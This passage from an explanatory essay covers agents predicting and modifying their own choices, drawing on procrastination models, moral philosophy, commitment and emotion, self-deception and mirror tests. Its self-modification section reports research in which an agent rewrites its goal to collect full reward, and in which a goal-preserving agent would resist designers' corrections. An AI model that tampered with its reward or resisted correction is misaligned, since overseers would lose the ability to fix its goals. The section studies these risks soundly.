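3. In week 1, waiting therefore means writing the report in week 2, which counts as 2.5. That is less than 3, so it waits one week.

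It writes the report in week 2, at a cost of 5 instead of the naive agent's 13.

In both examples, the sophisticated agent expects less from its later choices, so it finds waiting less attractive and acts sooner. Acting sooner helps an agent that tends to delay too long and harms one that tends to act too soon.

Even slight impatience can have large effects. Suppose β is 0.9 and a reward is worth 1 in week 1 and grows by 10% a week until it is worth 15.9 in week 30. The naive agent takes it in week 29, when it is worth 14.4. The sophisticated agent knows that it would take the reward in week 29 if it waited that long, so it would take it in week 28 instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. It therefore takes the reward in week 1, when it is worth 1.

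If the numbers are costs instead, the naive agent delays every week because 90% of a cost that is 10% higher is slightly less than the current cost. It ends up with a cost of 15.9, while the sophisticated agent does the task in week 2 at a cost of 1.1. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for tasks done once with a bounded cost and reward, slight impatience can cause severe losses only for naive agents when costs are immediate, and only for sophisticated agents when rewards are immediate.

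Self-prediction can also help when rewards are immediate, if the agent can avoid a harmful temptation by acting early. Suppose β is again one half and an agent can go out in only one of three weeks. Going out is worth 3 in week 1, 12 in week 2 but with a later cost of 16, and 7 in week 3. The naive agent skips week 1 because it expects to wait for week 3. In week 2, going out counts as 12 − 8 = 4, while waiting counts as only 3.5, so it goes out and loses 4 overall. The sophisticated agent foresees this and goes out in week 1 for a gain of 3.

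Waiting sometimes limits what the agent can do later. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, films in three successive weeks are worth 6, 11 and 21, and the agents count future films at half their value. With one coupon, the sophisticated agent goes in week 1 and the naive agent in week 2. With two coupons, each agent must use both, at most one a week. The sophisticated agent knows that if it goes in week 1, it will go again in week 2, for a present value of 6 + 5.5 = 11.5. If it skips week 1, it will have to see the two best films, for a present value of 5.5 + 10.5 = 16. It waits and gets 32 in total, while the naive agent goes in weeks 1 and 2 and gets 17.

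A sophisticated agent with one coupon would therefore benefit from some other way to restrict its choices, such as giving the coupon to a friend until week 4. A naive agent wouldn't do this because it doesn't expect to need it. People use alcohol clinics and savings clubs to restrict themselves, but they repeatedly expect to have more willpower tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

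### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers disagree about whether people should take their own future failings into account. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom a student asks to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and reviews the paper, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she accepts but doesn't review it, the student will get no job. She could review the paper, but if she accepts, she will freely choose not to.

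According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a version in 1986. *Possibilists* hold that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions she can perform. *Actualists* hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting. In effect, possibilists use the "max" from the Bellman equation, while actualists use the value of the policy she will follow.

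One objection to possibilism is that if the professor accepts, as it recommends, the student ends up without a job. The objection seems stronger when the stakes are higher, for example if someone will die unless she keeps her promise. A possibilist can reply that she ought to accept *and* review the paper, so the harm comes from her doing only half of this. A friend who knows her well could still advise her to decline, since good advice to someone who will do wrong need not describe what that person ought to do.

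Actualism seems to let people escape obligations by having bad characters. A diligent colleague in the same position would have to accept, but the professor's laziness excuses her. Actualism also seems to conflict with the principle in the logic of obligation that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. The best thing the professor can do is accept and review, so it seems she ought to do both, but actualists say she ought not to accept.

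Some philosophers try to keep part of each view. Timmerman describes a separate practical "ought" that accounts for a person's shortcomings. Under this "ought", she may have to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people may use predictions about themselves when they deliberate, but that what they would do if they were fully rational and strong-willed still matters.

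*Probabilism* offers an answer for people who think free choices leave the future open, so there may be no settled fact about what the professor would do. Ordinary expected value also gives sensible advice when she is uncertain. Suppose accepting and reviewing the paper is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting but not reviewing is worth 0. If she would review the paper with probability *q* after accepting, then accepting is worth 10*q*, so she should accept only if *q* is above 0.6.

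This is the same kind of calculation as the mouse's at dusk. To find the first move that will lead to the best result, an agent should use its best prediction of what it will do later. Whether it deserves blame for those later choices is a separate question. The prediction can mislead it, though, if deciding now could change what it does later.

### Being resolute

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational agent can be *resolute*. A resolute agent keeps to a plan because it made the plan, even if it would choose differently when considering the later step in isolation. In the film coupon example, such an agent decides in week 1 to wait for the film worth 13. In week 3 it keeps to that plan and refuses the film worth 8, although by its preferences at that moment it loses 1.5.

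The result is better in the long run and also when judged from week 1 or week 2. In week 1, a reward of 13 in week 4 counts as 6.5, more than twice the value of the film the sophisticated agent takes. The agent has reason to regret the plan only in week 3.

But the agent has to decide in week 3, and critics ask why a decision made two weeks earlier should still matter. If the agent's dislike of breaking its plans is greater than 1.5, it will wait, but then it has different preferences from the agent in the example. If it has no such dislike, it needs another reason to give up something it now prefers. A defender can answer that rationality applies to whole plans as well as single choices, but the critics deny this.

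Resoluteness doesn't settle Professor Procrastinate's case either. A resolute professor would accept the paper and review it, but in the example, this professor won't review it. Telling her to be resolute is similar to the possibilist's advice and fails for the same reason if she won't follow it.

An agent's choice model therefore has to predict how resolute the agent will be. If an agent resolves to wait and then gives in at week 3, it has behaved exactly like the naive agent. An agent that has kept similar plans before has more reason to rely on the next one.

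### Predicting a choice while making it

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that an agent can't coherently predict a choice while making it. Philosophers describe this as the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak version, that the agent can't give its options probabilities of zero or one, from a strong version, that it can't give them any probabilities.

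Spohn's argument for the strong version starts from the idea that a probability should show up in the bets a person would accept. For example, someone who thinks rain is 45% likely should pay up to 90 for a bet that pays 200 if it rains, but betting on one's own choice doesn't work like this.

Suppose an agent values action A at 5 and action B at 8. It can pay 4 for a bet that pays 8 if it does A. Winning would gain it 4, raising the value of A to 9, so it should take the bet and do A. If it can instead pay 1 for a bet that pays 3 if it does A, the value of A rises only to 7, so it should refuse the bet and do B. But the refused bet has better odds, because it costs a third of its payout and the accepted one costs half. An agent with a fixed probability for A that accepted the worse odds should also have accepted the better ones. Spohn concludes that the agent has no such probability.

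The argument depends on a close link between probabilities and bets. Rabinowicz accepts the link in order to examine the argument, but notes that one could reject it. A bet on A pays the agent to do A, whereas a bet on rain doesn't affect the weather. But the agent might have had a probability for A before anyone offered the bet, just as a shop can estimate how many people will buy bread at the usual price even though a discount would change the number.

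Spohn and Levi also argue that such probabilities would be useless for making the choice. The mouse at dusk weighs the danger of owls against the value of seeds, and the probability that it will stay is not one of its reasons to stay. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies to this and other arguments and suggests many other roles for such probabilities. Levi, in *DELIBERATION DOES CROWD OUT PREDICTION*, maintains his position against Rabinowicz. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the two sides often disagree only about words, because the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction holds in a model that defines probabilities by bets but fails in a simple extension of that model.

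Rabinowicz points out that most defenders of the claim apply it only to the choice an agent is currently making. A mouse choosing a patch in the afternoon may therefore still predict what it will do at dusk. When dusk comes, the mouse still has the evidence for that prediction, so it is unclear what happens to the prediction. Rabinowicz suggests a defender could say that the mind keeps the prediction but hides it from the part that makes the choice.

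Deciding to do something is different from predicting that one will do it. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip that controls a volunteer's thoughts and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict that she will walk without having decided to. Someone who decides to take a walk also expects to walk, but bases that expectation on their reasons for walking, not on evidence that they will.

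A prediction can also help bring about the choice it predicts. Suppose a task takes two days, each day's work costs 3, and finishing is worth 10. An agent that expects to give up tomorrow sees no point in working today. Tomorrow it has no reason to work, because one day isn't enough to finish, so its prediction comes true. But if it had worked today, it would have finished, since another day's work would cost 3 and bring it 10. The agent should have predicted what it would do tomorrow after each choice it could make today, rather than making one prediction regardless of today's choice.

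Even these conditional predictions are sometimes self-fulfilling. Suppose a dieter gives all future values half weight, and a slice of cake is worth 1 when she eats it but causes harm worth 1.5 later. Eating a slice today counts as 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so she is tempted. But a slice on a future day counts as half of 1 − 1.5, or −0.25, so she would prefer not to eat cake on other days.

If she believes that today's choice won't affect later ones, she eats the cake today and every day after. If she instead believes that eating today will lead her to eat every day, and that abstaining will lead her to keep abstaining, eating has a total value of 0.25 − 0.25*n*, where *n* is the number of days to come, so she should abstain if *n* is more than one. She can reason the same way tomorrow, which can make this belief correct. Two people with the same preferences can therefore behave differently because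 they predict their own choices differently, and both predictions can be correct.

If she knows which day will be the last, the diet fails in the same way as the sophisticated agent's plan to wait for the best film. She will eat on the last day whatever she did before, so abstaining on the day before can't prevent it. She will therefore eat on that day too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to today.

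Other choices may not be predictable, as with the agent that does the opposite of whatever it predicts. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the broader claim that full information about a free agent may not always be enough to predict what it will do, even if it doesn't choose at random.

### Changing one's own future choices

An agent that can alter itself can affect its later choices more directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that choose, at every step, both an action in the world and the policy or goal they will have at the next step.

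In their main example, a program plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a command that would replace its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose it wins 80% of its games now, and would win only 5% after the change because it would no longer care about winning. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of staying the same | Value of changing |
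|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Either | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future policy | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because every future would then look perfect. The ignorant agent expects to play as well as before, so it sees no difference between changing its goal and keeping it, and might change it by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that it would play badly after the change and cares about this, so it keeps its goal.

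Everitt and colleagues prove these results for agents that can change themselves in any way at any time. A hedonistic agent changes its goal even if it correctly predicts how it will then behave, so an agent needs more than an accurate choice model. It also has to judge its future behaviour by the goal it has now. A realistic agent, which does both, may still modify itself, for example to run faster, but every policy it adopts will serve its original goal equally well in the situations it actually reaches.

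This protects the agent's goal whether or not the goal is good. If the designers want to correct a mistake, a realistic agent will resist. It may also stop itself from exploring if exploration lowers the reward it expects, and might then never discover that its world model is wrong.

The result also depends on the agent's preferences staying consistent over time. Everitt and colleagues' agents discount the future at a constant rate. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated agent doesn't. It foresees that it won't wait for the best film, which gives it a good reason to change itself, and if it could rewrite its policy in week 1, it would make itself wait.

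Small errors in an agent's choices can be more dangerous. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choice may fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ at the start, because the agent discounts the future. It may therefore accept a change that causes a loss at step *t* of up to

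ε / γ^(*t*−1)

or the greatest possible loss, if that is smaller.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can earn at most 1 per step, so the total value of its future is at most 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps, reaching about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44, and the full 10 after 66. An agent that made errors of the same size in every situation but couldn't modify itself would never lose more than 0.01.

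These are worst cases, and a real agent might do much better. The losses also don't matter if the discounting reflects what the designers want, since they come late enough to count for very little at the start. But designers often discount only to make the calculation manageable, and then they would care about the agent's later performance.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. If an agent's estimate of the reward is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. It won't adopt a policy that looks worse by its nearly correct estimates. Mistakes in choosing are more dangerous because one may lead the agent to install a policy that makes bigger ones.

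Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew how large its errors were would be more reluctant to change itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent could make equally large errors when reasoning about it. A model of its own reliability would protect the agent only if the agent could judge its errors more accurately than it makes its other decisions.

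## Instincts that work because they cannot be overridden

Most of the built-in preferences described earlier make up for missing knowledge, so an agent that knew enough wouldn't need them. But an instinct for revenge can help even an agent that knows everything relevant, because other agents predict what it will do and act on those predictions.

### The theft game

Suppose a thief can steal something worth 10 to both him and its owner. The owner can then do nothing or retaliate. If she retaliates, she loses another 15 and the thief loses 30.

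| | Thief | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, no retaliation | +10 | −10 |
| Theft and retaliation | −20 | −25 |

An owner who decides after a theft whether to retaliate will let it pass, because she loses 10 if she does nothing and 25 if she retaliates. A thief who expects this will steal. Threatening him beforehand won't stop him, because he knows she will still prefer the smaller loss after the theft. But if any theft sends her into a rage in which she retaliates however much she loses by it, and the thief knows this, he leaves her alone, so she loses nothing and never has to retaliate.

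Economists call this a commitment problem. It resembles the problem of the impatient agent with the film coupon, except that the owner's preferences, unlike that agent's, don't change over time. She loses only because the thief can predict what she will do.

The instinct protects its owner only if thieves can recognise it. If a fraction *f* of owners retaliate and a thief can't tell which, he expects to gain

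10(1 − *f*) − 20*f* = 10 − 30*f*

from stealing, so he holds back only when more than a third of owners retaliate. Above a third, every owner is safe, including those who would never retaliate. Below a third, thieves rob everyone, and the retaliators lose 15 more than the rest. Retaliators therefore never do better than their neighbours, and they do worse if even a few thieves steal regardless. Selection would reduce their numbers until they no longer protected anyone.

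Some thieves may steal even from an owner they know will retaliate, perhaps because they are desperate or expect to escape. If a fraction *e* of thieves are like this, an owner known to retaliate loses 25*e* on average, while an owner known not to retaliate loses 10. The instinct helps the owner only while *e* is below 0.4.

Retaliators can lose less than other owners even if thieves sometimes misjudge who will retaliate. Suppose each owner looks either fierce or mild, and her looks match her temperament with probability *q*. If thieves rob only the mild-looking owners, a retaliator loses 25(1 − *q*) on average and any other owner loses 10*q*. Retaliators therefore lose less if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

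But if looks are right 80% of the time, thieves should rely on them only when between a ninth and two thirds of owners retaliate. With fewer retaliators, most fierce-looking owners are harmless, so thieves rob them too. The first few retaliators would therefore gain nothing, and something else would have to explain how the instinct became common enough to work. When more than two thirds of owners retaliate, thieves leave even mild-looking owners alone, so retaliators lose their advantage.

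### Emotions as commitments

The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions can solve such problems, and Robert Frank developed a similar idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). As Collins explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), anger makes people punish a cheat when they wouldn't bother if they calculated dispassionately, and guilt stops them from cheating when the same kind of calculation would lead them to cheat.

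Guilt can make a promise believable, just as anger can make a threat believable. Suppose an investor can give 10 to a partner who will turn it into 30 and has promised to return 15. If the partner will do whatever pays him most afterwards, he will keep all 30, so the investor keeps the 10 and the partner gets nothing. But if guilt would feel as bad to the partner as losing 20, keeping the money is worth only 10 to him and returning half is worth 15. The investor can then trust him, and the partner ends up with 15 instead of nothing. Love may work similarly. Someone who would leave as soon as a slightly better partner came along is a poor person to raise children with, so an attachment that ignores such comparisons makes a promise to stay more believable.

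Frank (1993), in *The Strategic Role of the Emotions*, describes the theory as individualistic in its method, so it depends on other people being able to recognise these emotions. If they couldn't, the angry owner would be worse off for protecting everyone else.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the theory from the study of credible threats and promises to recent psychological experiments. One of these, *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Proposers read a demand from the responder while watching a film clip of an angry or neutral face. When the demand was for 70% of the money, proposers offered more if the face was angry. The expression made no difference when the demand was for an even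 split, which is believable without any show of emotion.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment tested how people respond to angry faces, not whether people with angry faces carry out their threats. According to *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019), people in laboratories generally detect strangers' lies only slightly better than chance, well short of the 71% that retaliators need in the example. Neighbors may do much better because they have years to learn who has a temper.

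Words may also strengthen a threat. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which a spoken threat interacts with beliefs and emotions, and can greatly affect behaviour where standard analyses predict no effect. For instance, an owner who has warned a thief might expect him to stay away, and be angrier if he steals anyway.

One objection is that a mild owner could pretend to be fierce. If every owner did this, thieves would learn nothing from a fierce look. But a thief should still avoid fierce-looking owners as long as more than a third of them really retaliate, which allows up to two fakers for each retaliator. The fakers do slightly better than the retaliators, because when a desperate thief robs them, they don't lose even more by taking revenge. Faking should therefore spread to about that limit, unless it is difficult or risky. Defenders of the theory can point out that some signs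 of emotion, such as blushing, are hard to produce at will.

### How a planner can bind itself

A planner can sometimes get the same protection without the instinct. If the owner predicts that she wouldn't retaliate after a theft, she can deposit 20 with a neighbour, who will keep the money if she is robbed and doesn't retaliate. After a theft she would then lose 30 in total by doing nothing and 25 by retaliating, so she would retaliate. A thief who knows about the deposit won't rob her.

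However, the deposit works only if she can't renegotiate. After a theft, she could offer the neighbour 5 to cancel the agreement. He would rather have 5 than the nothing he gets if she retaliates, and she would rather pay 5 than 15. A thief who expects this bargain will still steal. She needs a neighbour who would refuse it, perhaps because he values his reputation for keeping agreements. She also needs a way to show thieves that the agreement exists.

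She could instead adopt a policy of retaliating and keep to it. This is resolute choice again, except that she now has to convince a thief, as well as herself, that she will retaliate. An artificial agent might do this by publishing its program, but the thief would have to verify that the agent runs that program and can't change it after the theft.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 for a similar policy, which he called constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser cooperates with others who have the same disposition, even when it would gain more by cheating them. Critics ask why a rational agent would keep to this disposition once cheating is the better option. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that Frank's theory depends on a version of constrained maximisation, which they think its critics have thoroughly discredited. They ask how much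 of the theory can survive without it.

At least one version avoids this objection. Suppose revenge is worth 20 to the owner when she is angry. She then prefers to retaliate, because it leaves her with −5 instead of −10. We only have to explain why evolution gave her a preference she can satisfy only by taking a further loss, not why a rational agent would act against its own preferences. The theft game explains this if thieves can see that she has the preference.

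The main advantage of self-binding is that a planner can choose when to use it. Suppose that in half of all places 10% of thieves steal regardless, and in the other half 80% do. An owner with the instinct loses 2.5 in the first kind of place and 20 in the second, for an average of 11.25. That is worse than never retaliating, which loses 10 everywhere. A planner that binds itself only in the first kind of place loses 6.25 on average, plus half the loss from binding itself. It does better than an owner who never retaliates if the loss from binding is less than 7.5.

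Instinct is better if nearly all places are like the first kind. An owner with the instinct then loses about 2.5 on average, while a planner loses that plus whatever it gives up to bind itself, or 10 if it would have to give up too much or can't arrange the binding in time. An angry person doesn't need a deposit, a cooperative neighbour, or to have foreseen the theft. Anger also shows on the face, which helps convince others.

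The owner needs neither the instinct nor a commitment to retaliate if she expects many more thefts and other thieves will hear what she did. She loses 15 by retaliating once, but preventing two later thefts saves her 20, so a planner would retaliate without any commitment. The instinct adds most when the theft is unlikely to happen again or nobody else will find out how she responded.

The owner's anger at theft is also useful only if she can't easily override it. If thieves knew she could calm herself whenever retaliation wasn't worth it, her anger wouldn't deter them. Giving control to whichever system makes better predictions usually improves an agent's choices, but here it would lead thieves to return.

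### False beliefs about oneself

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. Someone who believes their own exaggeration has no lie to hide, so they are less likely to look nervous or hesitate. An inaccurate self-model could therefore be more useful than an accurate one. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that other agents don't respond to what the agent knows.

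Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that self-deception avoids the mental effort of lying, and that people may punish a sincere mistake less than a lie. They also argue that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because conscious beliefs can differ from unconscious memories and attitudes, so a person may keep accurate information without being aware of it.

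Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory with 288 people who took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, with payments that rewarded honest estimates. The average should have been 50%, but it was 57.8% for people who didn't know about the interviews and 62.0% for those who did.

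That difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one person who had estimated 5%. The result held up in a second experiment with 400 people, where the averages were 54.4% and 60.8%. The researchers looked for other motives, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying, and found no evidence for them.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether confidence helped by giving the contestants feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time. This made some of them more confident than others who had done equally well. In the interviews, each contestant said only one sentence, giving their chance of being in the top two. For each percentage point of extra private confidence, interviewers rated that chance about 0.32 points higher. Part of the effect remained after the researchers accounted for the stated number, which suggests that interviewers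 also noticed how contestants looked or sounded.

Together, the two results imply a small benefit. The prospect of an interview raised confidence by about four to six points, which would raise an interviewer's rating by only one or two. The theory also predicts that self-deception matters more against people who are good at spotting lies. To test this, the researchers gave some interviewers a short lesson in lie detection, but too few contestants in those sessions happened to get misleading feedback for the results to mean much.

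Researchers have also studied how people come to believe what they want others to believe. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid people to argue for a particular view. The participants gathered information in a biased way, convinced themselves, and were then more persuasive. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically delusional*, found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance more and, when they could look for feedback, searched in ways that made good news more likely. The extra confidence made them more persuasive.

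Lamba and Nityananda's *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (2014) adds some evidence from outside the laboratory, in which observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. The causation could partly run the other way, since people whom others overrate may become overconfident. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* supports the claim about mental effort. People in that study reported less effort when deceiving themselves than when deliberately deceiving others, though such reports are a rough measure.

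Other evidence suggests that people can lie well without deceiving themselves. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, had people lie to each other in groups and concluded that the good liars were not especially self-deceptive. They were better than others at detecting lies, so knowing what gives a liar away may be an alternative to believing one's own lie. The study measured self-deception as a personality trait, so it doesn't rule out that people deceive themselves about particular things when it is useful.

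Critics can also ask why evolution would distort people's beliefs instead of making them better liars. Scientific American reports a similar objection to the idea that self-flattery exists to motivate people, which is that evolution could have made them more motivated without the false beliefs. Trivers's supporters can answer that other people would evolve to catch the better liars, but a sincere person isn't lying and so shows no signs of it.

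A false belief also affects choices that have nothing to do with persuasion. Someone who overestimates their strength may win an argument by looking confident, then start a fight they can't win. An accurate unconscious estimate of their strength could prevent the fight and still let them win the argument only if it guided the choice to fight without showing during the argument.

A planner can get some of the same benefit by choosing not to learn something. For example, a salesperson can ask not to be told the lowest price the owner would accept. They then can't reveal it by accident, and they don't have to believe anything false. The planner can also decide to find out later, when nobody is trying to infer what it knows from how it behaves.

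## Whether self-modelling is a matter of degree

The AI researcher Richard Ngo lists six criteria for how agent-like a system is. One is self-awareness, which he defines as a system's understanding that it is "a part of the world" and that its actions affect the world. The others are planning, judging plans by their outcomes, responding to large-scale and long-term effects, working as a unit towards one plan, and adapting plans when circumstances change. Ngo treats each criterion as a spectrum, so a system can be high on some and low on others. He offers the list as a starting point, not as a precise or complete account.

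Ngo thinks that a calculator probably meets none of the six criteria and that most animals are self-aware to some degree. More intelligence doesn't guarantee more self-awareness. He suggests that a very capable system that learned only from third-person data might have a sophisticated world model that leaves out the system itself.

His definition also combines two kinds of knowledge, and a program can have one without the other. A chess program takes into account that its moves change the board, but it has no information about the computer it runs on. A program that monitors a data centre may keep a record of its own computer among thousands of others, but have no information about how its reports affect what the engineers do. It isn't clear which program is more self-aware.

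### Five ways in which self-models differ

Self-models differ in how much of the agent they cover, how accurate they are, how far ahead they predict and how many of the agent's decisions use them. They can be explicit or only implicit in a policy.

The table compares four agents. The thermostat from the earlier example leaves its heater as it is at 20°C, so its next action depends on whether the heater is already on. The robot is Kwiatkowski and colleagues' four-legged one, and the planner is Yoo and colleagues' simulated agent with a choice model.

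| | Thermostat | Robot with a body model | Planner with a choice model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether its heater is on | How its body moves | Its own next actions | Body, habits, abilities and past |
| Accuracy | Right unless a part breaks | Good for one step, then worse | Best in familiar situations | Very uneven |
| Reach | None | One imagined attempt | Four steps | Decades |
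| Form | Mostly implicit | Explicit | Explicit | Both |
| Use | Its only decision | Practice, but not real walking | The actions it plans | Many decisions, but not all |

The human's self-model is the broadest and extends furthest into the future, but it doesn't come first in every row. A robot with good sensors can measure the angle of its knee more precisely than a person can sense theirs with their eyes shut. The robot and the planner can't be ranked against each other either, because the robot models its body while the planner models its choices.

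We could combine the rows into one score, but the ranking would depend on how much weight each row gets. Suppose a robot scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for coverage, while a person scores 0.6 and 0.8. If accuracy has weight *w* and coverage has weight 1 − *w*, the robot's combined score is higher only if *w* is above two thirds. Such a weight might be reasonable when designing a surgical robot, but not when choosing a babysitter.

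An implicit self-model can be as accurate as an explicit one, but it is harder to revise. Suppose two robots walk equally well on legs 30 cm long. One has a policy that suits that length, while the other stores the length as a number and uses it to plan each step. If an engineer fits both with 35 cm legs, the second robot only has to change the number, whereas the first has to learn to walk again.

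### Recognising oneself in a world model

Self-modelling may also be partly all-or-nothing. An agent either identifies something in its world model as itself or it doesn't, and this can matter more than how much detail the model contains.

The philosopher John Perry gave the best-known example in 1979. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, but Perry couldn't catch up. Then he realised the torn sack was in his own trolley, and he stopped to deal with it.

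Perry had correctly believed all along that a shopper with a torn sack was making a mess. He could have learned the shopper's height and exact route and still have kept walking. Even learning that the shopper was called John Perry might not have stopped him if he had forgotten his own name. He stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess". He called "I" an *essential indexical* because, if a description replaces it, the belief no longer explains why he stopped.

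A warehouse robot could have the same problem. Suppose it receives a map of 16 robots which shows that robot 7 is dragging a strap and blocking an aisle. If it is robot 7 but nothing in its program connects that label with the wheels it controls, it may wait forever for robot 7 to move. Four bits are enough to specify which of the 16 robots it is, but without them it can't apply anything on the map to itself, however detailed the map is.

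But an agent can also be unsure which thing is itself. For example, a robot that sees four bodies, one of which is its own, might start by giving each a 25% chance of being its own. It then sends random commands to turn left or right. Its own body turns as commanded 90% of the time, and any other body does so half the time by chance. Each match therefore multiplies the odds that a body is the robot's own by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the robot watches only one body, the probability that this body is its own rises from 25% to about 38% after one match, 86% after five in a row and 99% after ten.

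Self-identification can also cover only part of an agent. Some stroke patients insist that their paralysed arm belongs to someone else, though they have no such doubt about the rest of their body.

A defender of the discrete step can answer the example of the four bodies. A robot that is 86% sure which body is its own already has a place in its world model for "the body I control", and is unsure only about what belongs there. A robot without such a place couldn't represent that uncertainty. This seems right, but it makes the step quite small, because a robot can have a place for itself in its model and know almost nothing else about itself. The stroke patients also show that an agent may have many such connections, one for each part of its body, and lose some without losing the rest.

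Many agents never need to identify themselves. A mouse doesn't have to work out whose hunger it feels, because its hunger signals come only from its own body. An agent has to identify itself only if it gets information about itself in a form that could also be about others, such as a map or a reflection.

### Animals and mirrors

In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave four chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they reacted to their reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, but they soon began using the mirror to pick food from their teeth and look at parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke, they touched the marks much more often with the mirror than without it. Marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before didn't do this, and neither did macaques that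 had spent plenty of time with one. Gallup concluded that there was a sharp divide between apes, which had a concept of themselves, and monkeys, which did not.

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, makes such a divide harder to defend. In 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four wrasse scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after using a mirror to see a brown mark on their throats. In 2022, they reported the same result for all 14 new fish they tested. The fish didn't scrape without a mirror, or when they saw another fish with the same mark.

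The researchers injected the marks under the skin, so the marks might have itched. When they deliberately injected deeper, the fish did scrape without a mirror, but the usual shallow marks didn't make them do this. The fish didn't scrape at blue or green marks, probably because those don't look like parasites. If the researchers had used only those colours, every fish would have failed.

A failure is therefore weak evidence that an animal can't recognise itself. Suppose half of all species can recognise themselves but pass only 40% of the time because they often ignore the mark, and the other half never pass. A species that fails still has a 37.5% chance (0.3/0.8) of being able to recognise itself.

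In 2019, the primatologist Frans de Waal responded to the wrasse results by arguing that researchers shouldn't treat the mirror test as a dividing line. Every animal needs some sense of its own body. A monkey, for example, has to judge whether a branch will hold its weight. Capuchin monkeys fail the mirror test but still treat their reflection differently from a stranger. De Waal suggests that self-awareness builds up in layers, like an onion, and that many species are somewhere in between.

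The wrasse fit this view well, though passing the test may require only one narrow connection, between a parasite in the mirror and the fish's own throat. Passing doesn't show that a wrasse can predict its own choices. But wrasse may also use what they learn from a mirror in other ways. In a 2024 study, they attacked photographs of fish 10% larger and 10% smaller than themselves, but were less willing to attack the larger ones after seeing themselves in a mirror.

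### Language models that predict themselves

Researchers can ask a language model, a neural network that learns to continue text, about itself, but it is hard to tell whether its answer depends on anything an outsider couldn't find out. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that people normally know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the corresponding hypothesis for language models, that a model has an advantage in interpreting itself because it can use internal information that its behaviour doesn't reliably reveal.

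One test trains two models on the same record of the first model's behaviour, then compares how well each predicts what the first would do. If the first predicts better, it may be using internal information. Felix Binder and colleagues found such an advantage, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the overall evidence mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training greatly improved their predictions, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

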